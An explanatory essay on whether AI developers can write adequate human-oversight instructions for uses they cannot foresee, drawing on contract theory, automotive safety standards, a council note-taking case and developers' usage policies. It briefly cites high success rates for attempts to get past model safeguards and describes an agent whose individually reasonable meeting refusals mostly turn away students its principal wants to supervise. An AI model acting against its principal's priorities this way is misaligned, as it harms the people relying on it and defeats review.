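# Can AI developers specify adequate human oversight for uses they cannot foresee?

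## The question and the terms it needs

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks, such as summarising a document, answering questions or writing code. A fairly small number of companies train these models, and many more organisations build products on them or use those products. Because the models make mistakes, the companies that train them tell their customers that in certain situations a person must check what the model does. This checking is usually called human oversight, and for some uses it is the last safeguard against a wrong output harming someone.

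The companies write these instructions without knowing most of the ways their systems will be used. Earlier AI systems mostly did one job, such as scoring loan applicants. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers and customers often built those systems together, so both could at least foresee the possible harms. A company that builds a general-purpose model has no single customer or job in mind. Can it still give useful instructions about when a person must step in and what that person must be able to do?

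### From the developer to the person affected

Adult social care staff at Newcastle City Council in England use a product called Magic Notes to write up their conversations with residents, according to a description the council published in December 2025. A member of staff records the conversation on a council device. A speech model from Deepgram transcribes the recording (OpenAI's Whisper is the fallback), and a language model from OpenAI writes a summary. The member of staff checks and corrects the summary, then pastes it into the council's case management system, where it informs decisions about the resident's care. The council planned for up to 6,000 hours of recordings in a year.

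In this example, OpenAI is the upstream developer because it trains a general-purpose model and releases it to others. Beam, the company that makes Magic Notes, is the integrator because it builds a product on another company's model. The council is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished product on real cases. The member of staff who checks the draft is the reviewer, and the resident is the affected person. Other sources use these terms differently. The integrator is a "provider" in EU law and a "deployer" in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026).

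Real arrangements are more complicated than a chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 model providers and uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. One organisation can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its models and also runs its own chatbot. The map is densest around the large model providers and omits private deals, so it probably misses many of the small integrators and deployers whose reviewers do the checking.

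### What each party knows

OpenAI can test how often its model invents a statement when it summarises a conversation, but it cannot learn from such a test how long a social worker in Newcastle has between visits. Reed and colleagues describe a general pattern in which developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not the uses, while the people who use the product understand the use best and may know nothing about the failure modes. Integrators work between these two groups, adapting the model to the setting where harm can occur, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

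Integrators also know what standing instructions, called system prompts, they have given the model. The others often do not know these instructions, which can change a model's behaviour considerably. Each organisation along the chain can add its own, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), deployers and users are often unaware of what the others added. The deployer knows its caseloads, its staff and their training. The reviewer in Newcastle was in the room, so can recognise a sentence that the resident never spoke. The resident knows whether the note is true, but may not know which companies' models produced it.

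Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of each party's view its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps also whom those parties deal with, and little beyond that. Better documentation would extend the horizon somewhat. Reed and colleagues note that suppliers withhold some knowledge of risks, most likely for commercial reasons, and sometimes don't notice that they have created a risk. Other risks come from the combination of several companies' components and appear only once the product is in use. The developer could not have warned of these in its documentation, because nobody knew of them at the time.

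Attitudes make the gap worse. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) describes interviews in which developers near the top of the chain thought their work too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, while people further down felt unequipped to fix the flaws they inherited. Something similar seems to have happened in British social work. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports on a study of transcription tools across 17 local authorities by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. Social workers took full responsibility for the output, including faults they were badly placed to see. They had caught false reports of suicidal ideation, but a slight, persistent gender bias in the summaries would be harder to catch, probably because it only shows when someone compares many notes.

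### The parts of an oversight instruction

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. An oversight instruction is the upstream developer's statement of when a human overseer is necessary, who it must be and what they must be able to do. A complete instruction specifies which cases trigger a review, who must review them, what the reviewer sees, what the reviewer may change or stop, and how much time the reviewer has.

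Newcastle's own rules for its staff show what the five parts look like when someone who knows the setting fills them in.

| Part | The rule at Newcastle City Council |
|---|---|
| Which cases | Every case note |
| Who reviews | The practitioner responsible for the note, after training |
| What they see | A draft transcript and a summary |
| What they may change or stop | They may edit anything before the note enters the case system, and they do not use the tool if the resident objects |
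| How much time | Not specified |

The missing entry matters because some of the social workers in Parker's account spent a few minutes checking and others spent hours, and Parker finds it unclear how much checking these outputs need. The deployer wrote the rules. OpenAI could hardly have written them, because it would have needed to know about the case system and the practitioners.

Each part can fail separately. The trigger determines which errors a reviewer can see. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hiring tool that reduces the reviewer's caseload by removing applicants whom the AI evaluated in an obviously fair way. This helps only if the tool sorts applicants well. The reviewer may have conflicting roles, since a manager who must recruit the best candidates may be a poor guard against unfairness in the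 ranking. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may drift towards it, which is an instance of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should reject it.

The power to intervene has to fit the setting. Sterz and colleagues say that a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, the reviewer may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. A stop button that does not work, or an override available for only a split second, gives the reviewer no power. Sterz and colleagues also require that reviewers control their own attention and want to reduce the risk. Those conditions depend mostly on the job and the employer, and it is hard to see how an upstream developer's document could secure them.

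Researchers disagree somewhat over who counts as an overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the term for a person who is prepared and able to intervene but who doesn't have to act in every decision. On that definition, the Newcastle practitioner is part of the process and not an overseer, because no note reaches the file without them. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to be both. Their looser usage is more practical for judging developers' instructions, and "reviewer" covers people whether or not every decision requires their action.

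### What would make an instruction adequate

An oversight instruction is adequate if people who follow it catch harmful errors often enough for the stakes. Let *t* be the share of harmful errors that occur in cases the instruction requires people to review, and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers notice and correct in time. Reviewers then catch a share *t* × *c* of all harmful errors. If a product handles *N* cases and makes a harmful error in a share *p* of them, *N* × *p* × (1 − *t* × *c*) harmful errors go uncaught.

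Suppose, with invented numbers, that a council produces 10,000 notes and that 100 of them contain a harmful error. The trigger captures 90 of the 100, and reviewers catch 80% of those, which is 72. The other 28 enter the files. The council might accept that if the typical error is a wrong appointment date, but probably not if it is a false report of suicidal ideation. Whether the same instruction is adequate therefore depends on the office using it, and the upstream developer knows neither the stakes nor the value of *c*.

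Following an instruction has to mean carrying out its steps, whatever the result. Otherwise an instruction to catch every error would be adequate by definition. Oversight can also fail because people don't follow the instruction, but the test sets that aside. The test must also account for harm that reviewers cause, since a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but make the product useless.

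"Often enough" is the weakest part of the definition. Sterz and colleagues take "effective" to mean effective enough for the concrete context, but don't specify how effective that is. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* attributes the difficulty to the lack of any ground truth for "safe enough". Measurement can estimate *t* and *c*, but somebody still has to decide how many errors are tolerable, and a developer who cannot foresee the use is poorly placed to do so.

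### Three ways for a use to be unforeseen

Some uses are not on the developer's list. Wang and colleagues argue that many uses of general-purpose models are hard, if not impossible, to foresee. Other companies can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and the original developer may not know that they did so or why. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* describes these companies as numerous, diverse and rapidly growing in number, and warns that they can compromise a model's safety features. An unlisted use does not trigger review. For example, an instruction that requires review for medical, legal and financial advice does not cover a deployer's other high-stakes uses.

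Other uses are on the developer's list, but the developer cannot know the conditions in which people will work. Note-taking in social care is easy to predict, but Parker found that some social workers let the tool run in internal meetings, some dictated to it while travelling between appointments, and some avoided it with certain families. A developer can write a sensible trigger for "notes about vulnerable people" and still have no basis for saying who is qualified to check them or how long a check takes. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue that a model's specific outcomes are likely to be unforeseeable even when the general domain is predictable. This kind of unforeseen use is probably the easiest to overlook, because the developer's list looks complete.

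Users may also conceal what they are doing. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that companies selling access to AI models over the internet typically ran few checks, if any, on customers' identities or intentions. Better wording will not stop a customer who never meant to comply. Developers can try to learn more about their customers or monitor how they use the service, but Cobbe and colleagues expect such measures to show them only one or two steps down the chain. Concealment is not always malicious. Parker mentions "shadow use" of generic tools, and if staff adopt a tool without telling their employer, the employer does not know that it needs to appoint a reviewer.

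### How instructions travel

Developers have several vehicles for an oversight instruction:

- A model card is a document that a developer releases with a model to state its intended uses, limits and test results; large developers publish a longer version called a system card.
- A usage policy is the developer's published set of rules on what customers may and may not do with its models.
- Contract terms bind a particular customer, although smaller customers typically get a standard form that they cannot negotiate.
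- A licence grants permission to use or modify a model on stated conditions, and it matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's servers.
- A technical standard is a specification, usually from a standards body, that many companies can build to and test against.
- A built-in control is an oversight step inside the software or equipment itself, such as an approval prompt or a stop function.

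Most of these work only if someone reads them and passes them on. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann 2026) describes the intended sequence: the integrator uses the developer's model card to assess risks, then writes documentation for its own product, which the deployer follows. The original developer cannot itself ensure that a person is present when the product runs. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown 2023) argues that information must also pass from deployer to supplier, because a deployer that discovers a fault often cannot fix it and the supplier can. A built-in control depends less on readers, but an integrator may be able to remove it, and an approval prompt works only if someone pays attention to it.

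Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Theory can establish, under certain assumptions, what an instruction could achieve without knowledge of the use. Developers' own texts are good evidence of what they ask for, but almost no evidence of what happens afterwards. Product-safety law offers experience with makers who could not foresee every use of their goods, though customers can change an AI system's function by rewriting a prompt, which they cannot do with a product such as a drill. AI legislation sets out the parties' duties to one another, and audits can check whether the instructions arrived and whether anyone acted on them. Experiments come closest to measuring *c*, usually under simpler conditions than those in a working office. Usage data reveal uses that nobody listed, but only where the developer can observe them, which excludes most use of open-weight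 models. Case reports can trace how a particular review failed, but provide very little evidence of how often reviews fail.

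## Theory: what can be specified without knowing the use

Economists and lawyers studied a version of this problem long before general-purpose AI models existed. Parties to a contract must agree in advance on what each will do in circumstances that neither can fully foresee. A complete contract would specify this for every possible circumstance. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts And Renegotiation*, explain why real contracts are typically incomplete. Listing every relevant contingency is often impracticable, and the parties may be unable to describe a circumstance in enough detail for an outsider, such as a court, to verify later that it occurred.

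An upstream developer cannot list every setting in which someone will use its model, and some of the conditions it would most like to impose are hard to verify. For example, if its instructions require a competent person to read each output carefully, an auditor can check whether someone clicked "approve" but will struggle to find out how carefully they read.

### Filling the gaps in an incomplete contract

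Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to AI. They study the reward function, which scores an AI system's actions, so their results apply to instructions for customers only by analogy. They write that contracts are incomplete because drafters fail to think of some circumstances, decide that covering others isn't worth the effort, and leave out terms that would cost too much to enforce. The parties also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or expect a court with better information to fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in a reward function are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should look for the best incomplete specification. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, because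 a complete contract would have to define the right behaviour for every pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs.

People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. A human worker with an equally narrow contract would walk around the vase, because breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

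Oversight instructions are written for people, so they can rely on the same background. A social worker doesn't need a rule from OpenAI to know to remove a false report of suicidal ideation from the notes. But professional custom mostly covers errors that the profession already knows. It probably helps little with detecting a slight bias across hundreds of machine-written summaries, or with deciding how long to spend checking each one. A developer's warnings are therefore most useful when they describe failures that a competent reader would not expect.

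Someone also has to decide what happens in cases the contract doesn't cover. A core result in this branch of economics is that the parties jointly do best when this authority goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the outcome. For human oversight, that is usually the deployer, who sets the caseload and chooses the staff. Authority on paper may not be enough, however. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the capacity to carry it out. A reviewer who is allowed to reject any output but cannot see the evidence behind it has little more than formal authority.

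The theory also implies that conditions that are easy to verify can draw effort away from work that is harder to verify. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. It can be better not to reward the measurable task. Similarly, reviewers who must record an approval for every output may record them all but pay less attention to the outputs.

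Developers can revise their instructions as they learn more. Hart and Moore found that the parties' freedom to renegotiate a contract severely limits the revisions they can build into it. This limit probably matters less when customers accept standard terms that the developer can change on its own. The larger drawback is that revisions come too late for people already harmed by an unforeseen use.

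### Rules in advance or judgement afterwards

A developer that cannot write a precise instruction can write a vague one and leave its meaning to be decided later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this choice for lawmakers. A rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. The law could list the substances or leave a court to decide whether a particular release was hazardous. For AI oversight, "a lawyer must check every draft contract before the client receives it" is a rule, and "use human review appropriate to the risk" is a standard.

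Rules typically cost more to create than standards, but that cost arises only once. Standards cost more each time they are used, because people must work out what the standard means for them and adjudicators must do so again. Suppose a rule costs £10,000 more to write than a standard but saves £20 each time somebody applies it. The rule is then cheaper overall after 500 cases. Rules therefore suit situations that are frequent and similar enough for one answer to fit them all, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

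Note-taking in social care may well be common enough to justify a detailed rule, but a developer cannot write one for a use it has never heard of. A standard, such as "appropriate human review" in a usage policy, works only if somebody eventually applies it to particular cases. Kaplow assumes a legal system in which adjudicators do this. A usage policy may have no comparable body behind it, and a deployer may learn what was appropriate only after an accident, if at all.

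Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree, since a law can offer a partial list or state the criteria that a court will use. He also argues that detail can be worthwhile even if most people ignore it. Most drivers will never read the rules on routes for hazardous cargo, but drivers who carry such cargo every week will, and the benefit comes from them. Similarly, a long technical section in a model card could be worth writing for the few integrators whose products can do serious harm, provided they read it.

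### Safety depends on the whole system

Safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson have long treated safety as a property of a whole system, not of a single component. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that engineers therefore cannot simply reuse a component's safety analysis, because a behaviour that matters for safety in one system may be irrelevant in another.

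McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, who need to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. That human control would do little to protect a care home resident whom the robot is helping out of bed.

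The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to AI models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They point out that the text of a phishing email can be ordinary. It might tell the recipient that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write any phishing email would have to refuse to write emails at all. A reviewer told to check suspicious messages would have the same difficulty if they saw only the text.

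This argument is less damaging to oversight instructions than the essay's title suggests, because the essay is mainly about misuse, while most human review is mainly meant to catch a model's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies to accidents, though less strongly, and they set aside people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that some safety measures belong in the product or its setting but holds that others belong in the model, and that choosing takes judgement in each case. Studying the model can thus show how it fails, though not how much harm a failure will do.

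### How car suppliers work without knowing the car

Car industry suppliers regularly build safety-related parts for vehicles they know little about. For example, a company may sell the same microcontroller to many customers. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The procedure below follows Šljivo and colleagues and the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association.

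1. The supplier assumes a context. It writes down what the part will have to do to keep the vehicle safe and what will surround it. For a part with a known vehicle, the design of that vehicle would provide this information.
2. The supplier gives each assumed safety requirement an integrity level, which determines how rigorously it must develop and test the part, and then does that work.
3. It assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the part meets the assumed requirements.
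4. It writes a safety manual for the integrator. The manual sets out the assumed requirements, the "assumptions of use" that the integrator must fulfil, and any checks to perform during integration.
5. The integrator works out the safety requirements of its own system and compares them with the assumed ones.
6. The integrator checks that every assumption of use holds.
7. If something does not match, the integrator adds safety measures or rejects the part. It must also justify any departure from the manual and find another way to meet the safety requirements that the part leaves open.

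The supplier's assurances hold only if the real system matches the one the supplier assumed. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chipmaker's product documentation, therefore makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all assumptions of use.

ZVEI's example of a steering-column lock illustrates where such conditions come from. The lock must never engage while the car is moving. Its software receives the car's speed from another control unit, so a false reading of zero could lock the steering on a motorway. The software's developers can make it reject messages that fail an integrity check, but they cannot ensure that the other unit measures the speed correctly, so they have to pass that requirement to whoever designs the whole system.

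Computer scientists express the same division of labour as an assume-guarantee contract. Šljivo and colleagues write it as a pair ⟨*A*, *G*⟩, in which the component provides the guarantees *G* if its environment satisfies the assumptions *A*, and the contract guarantees nothing if *A* is false. They distinguish strong contracts, which must hold in every system the maker intends the component for, from weak contracts, which hold only in some of those systems. They demonstrate the method on software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position in two different construction machines. A weak contract can record, for instance, that an algorithm achieves a certain accuracy on machines with certain physical properties.

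The idea is also attractive for AI supply chains because one component's guarantees can satisfy another's assumptions. An integrator could guarantee that its product always displays the source recording beside the summary, and the deployer could design its review procedure on that assumption. Some assumptions would have to stay informal. Šljivo and colleagues accept this even for machine parts, because writing every safety-relevant fact in formal notation is impractical.

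### Instructions that state conditions

An upstream developer could write conditional oversight instructions that specify what must be true of the setting before anyone relies on the product, without naming a particular use. For a model that summarises conversations, such an instruction might read: "Rely on the summaries only if the reviewer can consult the recording and change the text, and if a trial on your own cases shows that the errors left after review stay below a limit you have set."

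Such an instruction covers uses the developer didn't list, because it doesn't depend on a list. If the developer knows the use but not the working conditions, the instruction requires the integrator or deployer to find out what they are. It doesn't help when a customer hides the use and skips the trial.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a documentation template that comes close to this. For each method of supervision, developers record the risk it addresses, the people involved, the ways it can fail, the plan for reviewing it, and the "feasibility conditions" it needs to work. The paper also describes how a change of use can break a condition without any change to the system. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, and that safeguard is lost if the car starts taking children to school. Another car may pull over after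 a fault and wait for someone inside to notice, but nobody will notice if it is delivering parcels with no one on board.

The earlier formula for uncaught errors helps to separate what the developer can supply from what it cannot. If the reviewer sees every case, then with a harmful-error rate *e* and a catch rate *d*, the share of cases with an uncaught error is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose two offices follow the same instruction to have a trained person check every summary. One has clear recordings and reviewers who were present at the conversation, while the other has noisy recordings and reviewers who were not there.

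| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate, *e* | 2% | 8% |
| Reviewer's catch rate, *d* | 90% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Uncaught errors in 10,000 cases | 20 | 480 |
| Catch rate needed to let through no more than 0.5% | 75% | 93.75% |

The second office lets through 24 times as many errors, although both offices follow the instruction exactly. The last row rearranges the formula to give the minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch to keep uncaught errors at or below a limit *L*. That share is 1 − *L*/*e*, which for the second office is 1 − 0.5/8, or 93.75%. If its reviewers cannot catch that many, the office needs a better model, clearer recordings or a higher limit. Without one of these, it should not use the product for this work.

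The developer can supply the formula and describe how to run the trial, but the values of *e*, *d* and *L* must come from the office. Manheim and Homewood suggest a similar measure, coverage × detection × remediation, which splits the catch rate into noticing an error and correcting it. The split is useful because missed errors and uncorrected errors need different remedies. Reviewers who notice 90% of errors but can correct only half of those in time have an effective catch rate of 45%, and more training in spotting errors would barely help.

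### What the developer can guarantee

The comparison with car parts is weakest on the developer's side of the contract. A microcontroller has a specified function, and its maker can test whether it performs that function. McDermid and colleagues observe that engineers can say what a conventional system is deviating from because its scope is narrow. Nobody has a comparable specification for everything a language model might do, so its developer can guarantee much less.

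Safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, but in the model evaluations that McDermid and colleagues considered in January 2025, attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of cases. The comparison is rough, because those tests used deliberate attacks and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. McDermid and colleagues say that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use. Better models reduce *e* for many tasks, but a good average score on a developer's test does not give the value of *e* for one council's recordings.

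Working out of context is difficult even for car parts. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes problems in using the approach between carmakers, their direct suppliers and chipmakers. One of its three authors advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit in several arrangements: one at each wheel, one on the rear axle with one at each front wheel, or only at the rear. Analysing all the arrangements was harder than analysing an actual design would have been. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than the motor had arrangements, too many to list.

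A developer can still provide a lot of information that is true in every setting. McDermid and colleagues suggest that it should describe classes of deviation, the general ways in which its model departs from what people intend, and that those who know the setting should work out what each class would mean there. They borrow the idea from a method that chemical engineers use to look for hazards. The engineers take each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if it were missing, present when it should not be, too great or of the wrong substance. For a tool that writes case notes, a missing item might be a resident's disclosure of abuse, and an unwanted one might be a statement the resident never made. If the developer reports that its model produces both kinds of error, the council using the tool can work out which would do more harm and who would notice.

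A developer can also warn about shared weaknesses without knowing the use. Engineers call it a common mode failure when several safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues point out that two AI models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If a deployer uses one model to write summaries and a closely related one to choose which summaries a person should check, the reviewer may therefore get the wrong cases.

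McDermid and colleagues sketch a modular safety case to join the two kinds of work. The developer's evidence about the general model supports an argument about a model for a particular purpose, which supports an argument about the whole system, including its human oversight. They call the deviation classes speculative and expect that analysts could not do this work by hand at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI.

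### What the integrator can check

A conditional instruction relies on companies further down the chain to check its conditions, so it works only as well as they can check them. Some checks are easy. An integrator can see whether its product displays the recording and whether the reviewer can edit the text. A deployer can count how many cases each reviewer handles in a day.

Measuring how many errors get through takes more work. Suppose an office wants to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.5% of its cases contain an uncaught error. It would need to pick about 600 cases at random after the normal review and find no uncaught errors in them. Somebody would have to check each case by a more careful method than the review being tested. Even an office with a true rate of 0.2%, well within the limit, would pass only about 30% of the time. A fairer test would allow a few uncaught errors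 and use a larger sample. This seems feasible for a product with thousands of cases a month, but a small charity that writes 40 summaries a month would need 15 months to collect even 600.

The office could instead plant known errors in the drafts and count how many its reviewers catch. This takes fewer cases, but it gives a good estimate of *d* only if the planted errors resemble the model's real ones and the reviewers don't know which drafts are part of the test. Researchers have measured catch rates in experiments, but rates from other people doing other tasks are a poor substitute for testing the office's reviewers on its own drafts.

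Trial results also go out of date. A car supplier can sell a part that many projects use without modification, but a model developer may replace its model several times a year. Each replacement can change how often the model errs and how easy its errors are to spot. The instruction would have to specify which changes require a new trial, and the developer would have to announce those changes.

Car suppliers have not fully solved this half of the problem either. Šljivo and colleagues found that ISO 26262 specifies the information needed for integration but gives no guidance on how to capture and validate the assumptions systematically. ZVEI warns that users of a ready-made part can easily miss the work they must do themselves. Car manufacturers at least have safety engineers and a shared standard, while many companies that build on AI models are small and have neither. A developer that hands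 them a list of assumptions may therefore have protected itself more than the people affected. The developer could partly remedy this by supplying the test as software, with sampling and planted errors included, and leaving the deployer to provide the cases and the limit.

### When reviewing each action is not enough

The calculation so far treats the model's work as separate cases, each of which is right or wrong. This suits a summary or a draft letter better than the work of AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot oversee agents adequately by reacting to what they do. An agent that needs approval for every step is no longer autonomous, so there is little point in using it. But if a person looks only at overall patterns afterwards, the harm may already have happened.

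The main example is an agent that handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. It declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor considers supervising them one of her main duties and would object to the pattern. A reviewer who checked the refusals one by one would probably approve them all, so *e* in the formula would be close to zero and the instruction would appear to work perfectly.

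Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms, called a "normative agenda", before the agent acts. The agenda states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules give no clear answer, and when it must hand a decision to a human. The person later reviews the agent's conduct across many actions and revises the agenda. The person still reacts to individual actions, but the agenda determines when.

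Baum and colleagues accept that specifications are incomplete. They say that requiring the person to list every relevant consideration in advance would recreate the problem they want to solve, so they ask only for what she can state now, in a form she can revise. They expect much of the content to come from her existing roles, such as supervisor or employee, roughly as custom fills the gaps in a contract.

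By default the deployer writes the agenda, since it depends on commitments that an upstream developer cannot know. The developer has to build a system that can represent the agenda as reasons with exceptions, keep records that let a person compare the agent's behaviour with it, and adopt revisions quickly. Baum and colleagues leave open whether developers should also supply default agendas and triggers for handing over to a human. A developer could test several of the system's required properties without knowing the use, for example by changing an agenda and measuring whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

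The proposal is a philosophical account that has not been tested in a trial. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, and that the work would overwhelm a person without support. They also limit the account to a single human principal. It does not yet cover oversight shared by several people, or cases where the principal is an institution, as it usually is in a council, hospital or company.

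They argue that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if those agents need this kind of oversight and current systems cannot support it. Manheim and Homewood similarly hold that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that whoever develops or deploys a system must argue that its supervision is sufficient for the risk. A conditional instruction can state that nobody may rely on the product until the conditions hold. The developer can write this without knowing the use, but the decision to stop usually falls to an integrator or deployer that has already paid for the product.

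## What developers' published rules require

Two of the largest upstream developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, require a person to review what their models produce in some situations. Anthropic's new *Usage Policy* (2026), which governs the Claude models, took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's new *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Anthropic mostly lists the uses that need review, while OpenAI describes the kind of effect on a person that makes review necessary and gives examples of where to expect it. Anthropic also has separate rules for physical equipment, and these are the most similar to the conditions that car suppliers attach to a part when they don't know which vehicle it will go into.

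### Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires human review of recommendations in 11 "High-risk Areas": legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Anthropic lists the acts covered in each area. In employment, they include rejecting a candidate and setting a worker's shifts or evaluating their performance. In education, they include grading an exam that determines admission, unless it is multiple-choice.

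A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone gives it as advice to an individual who might rely on it, or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, a licence if the law requires one for the activity, and the authority to change the recommendation. They remain responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. The deployer must also tell the affected person that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name the company whose model was used.

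Disclosure can help catch errors. The affected person often knows facts that the reviewer doesn't, such as whether they missed a rent payment, and may be more willing to question a decision if they know that AI was involved. However, Anthropic doesn't require the deployer to explain how to object.

Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully", though a lot depends on the word. A benefits officer might see an applicant's name, the word "refuse" and a button to overrule it, and spend five seconds on each case. Few people would call this a meaningful review, even if the officer is qualified and has full authority, but the policy doesn't specify what the officer should see or how long the check should take. A developer can hardly set those two requirements itself. It could tell the deployer to work them out, for example by running a trial, but Anthropic doesn't.

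### What the exclusions remove

Anthropic exempts work that is related to a high-risk recommendation but doesn't provide one. This includes general information about the law or an illness, help understanding a decision that a qualified person has already made, and "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not itself the final recommendation.

This last exclusion would matter for a tool like Magic Notes. Newcastle's tool runs on OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's policy doesn't apply to it. But if an integrator built a similar tool on Claude, a summary of a social worker's conversation would probably count as internal summarisation. A false report of suicidal ideation could then enter the file without breaching the review requirement. If a model later recommended ending the resident's care package, a qualified person would have to review that recommendation, and might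 do so by reading the false note.

Anthropic also waives review for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual, where the law permits. The waiver covers paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify.

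Presumably, the reasoning is that a mistaken approval rarely hurts the person who receives it, and the waiver could free a lot of reviewers' time. If an insurer's model recommends paying 800 out of 1,000 claims in full, reviewers have 200 cases left and can spend five times as long on each. But a person who receives a benefit by mistake may have to repay it. The waiver can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the model approves one group's valid claims immediately but recommends refusing many of another group's valid claims. Even if reviewers correct every wrongful refusal, the second group waits longer, and reviewers who never see the approvals are unlikely to notice.

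### Rules for equipment

Anthropic's rules for physical actions apply to hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval if it can move through a space where people are present, apply enough force to injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems such as alarms, or run an industrial process in which a fault could injure someone. Most of these categories describe what the equipment can do rather than its purpose, so the rules cover a robot arm strong enough to crush a hand whether it is used in a bakery, a warehouse or a business Anthropic did not foresee.

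Anthropic requires the following controls:

- A qualified individual must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time.
- If that individual intervenes, or the connection to Anthropic's services drops, the equipment must come to a halt or stay in a safe state.
- The equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any limits that keep it within safe bounds, such as limits on speed, force, temperature or dose.

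An integrator can test much of this before it knows where the equipment will be used. It can unplug the network cable to check that the arm stops, or send a command that exceeds the speed limit to check that the controller blocks it. The independent limits are especially valuable because they work even when nobody is paying attention, and because people react slowly. If an observer takes a second and a half to notice a wrong movement and press the stop button, an arm moving at two metres a second travels three metres in that time, while an arm limited to 0.2 metres a second travels 30 centimetres.

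The integrator or deployer still has to choose the values. The care-home robot that McDermid and colleagues describe needs a force limit suited to frail residents, and Anthropic can't calculate that for every robot. The safe state also depends on the use. An arm can usually freeze safely above a conveyor belt, but perhaps not while it is lifting someone out of bed. Anthropic also doesn't state how many machines one person may watch at once.

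The rules also leave a gap because they apply only when hardware acts without human approval. Anthropic separately excludes commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment executes them. A machine whose operator approves every movement therefore needs no independent speed limit under this policy, even if the operator approves everything without looking. Machinery law may still require one, and Anthropic states that its rules don't replace such law. But dropping the requirement seems a mistake, because these machines rely most on the operator's attention and a speed limit works without it.

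### How Anthropic's text has changed

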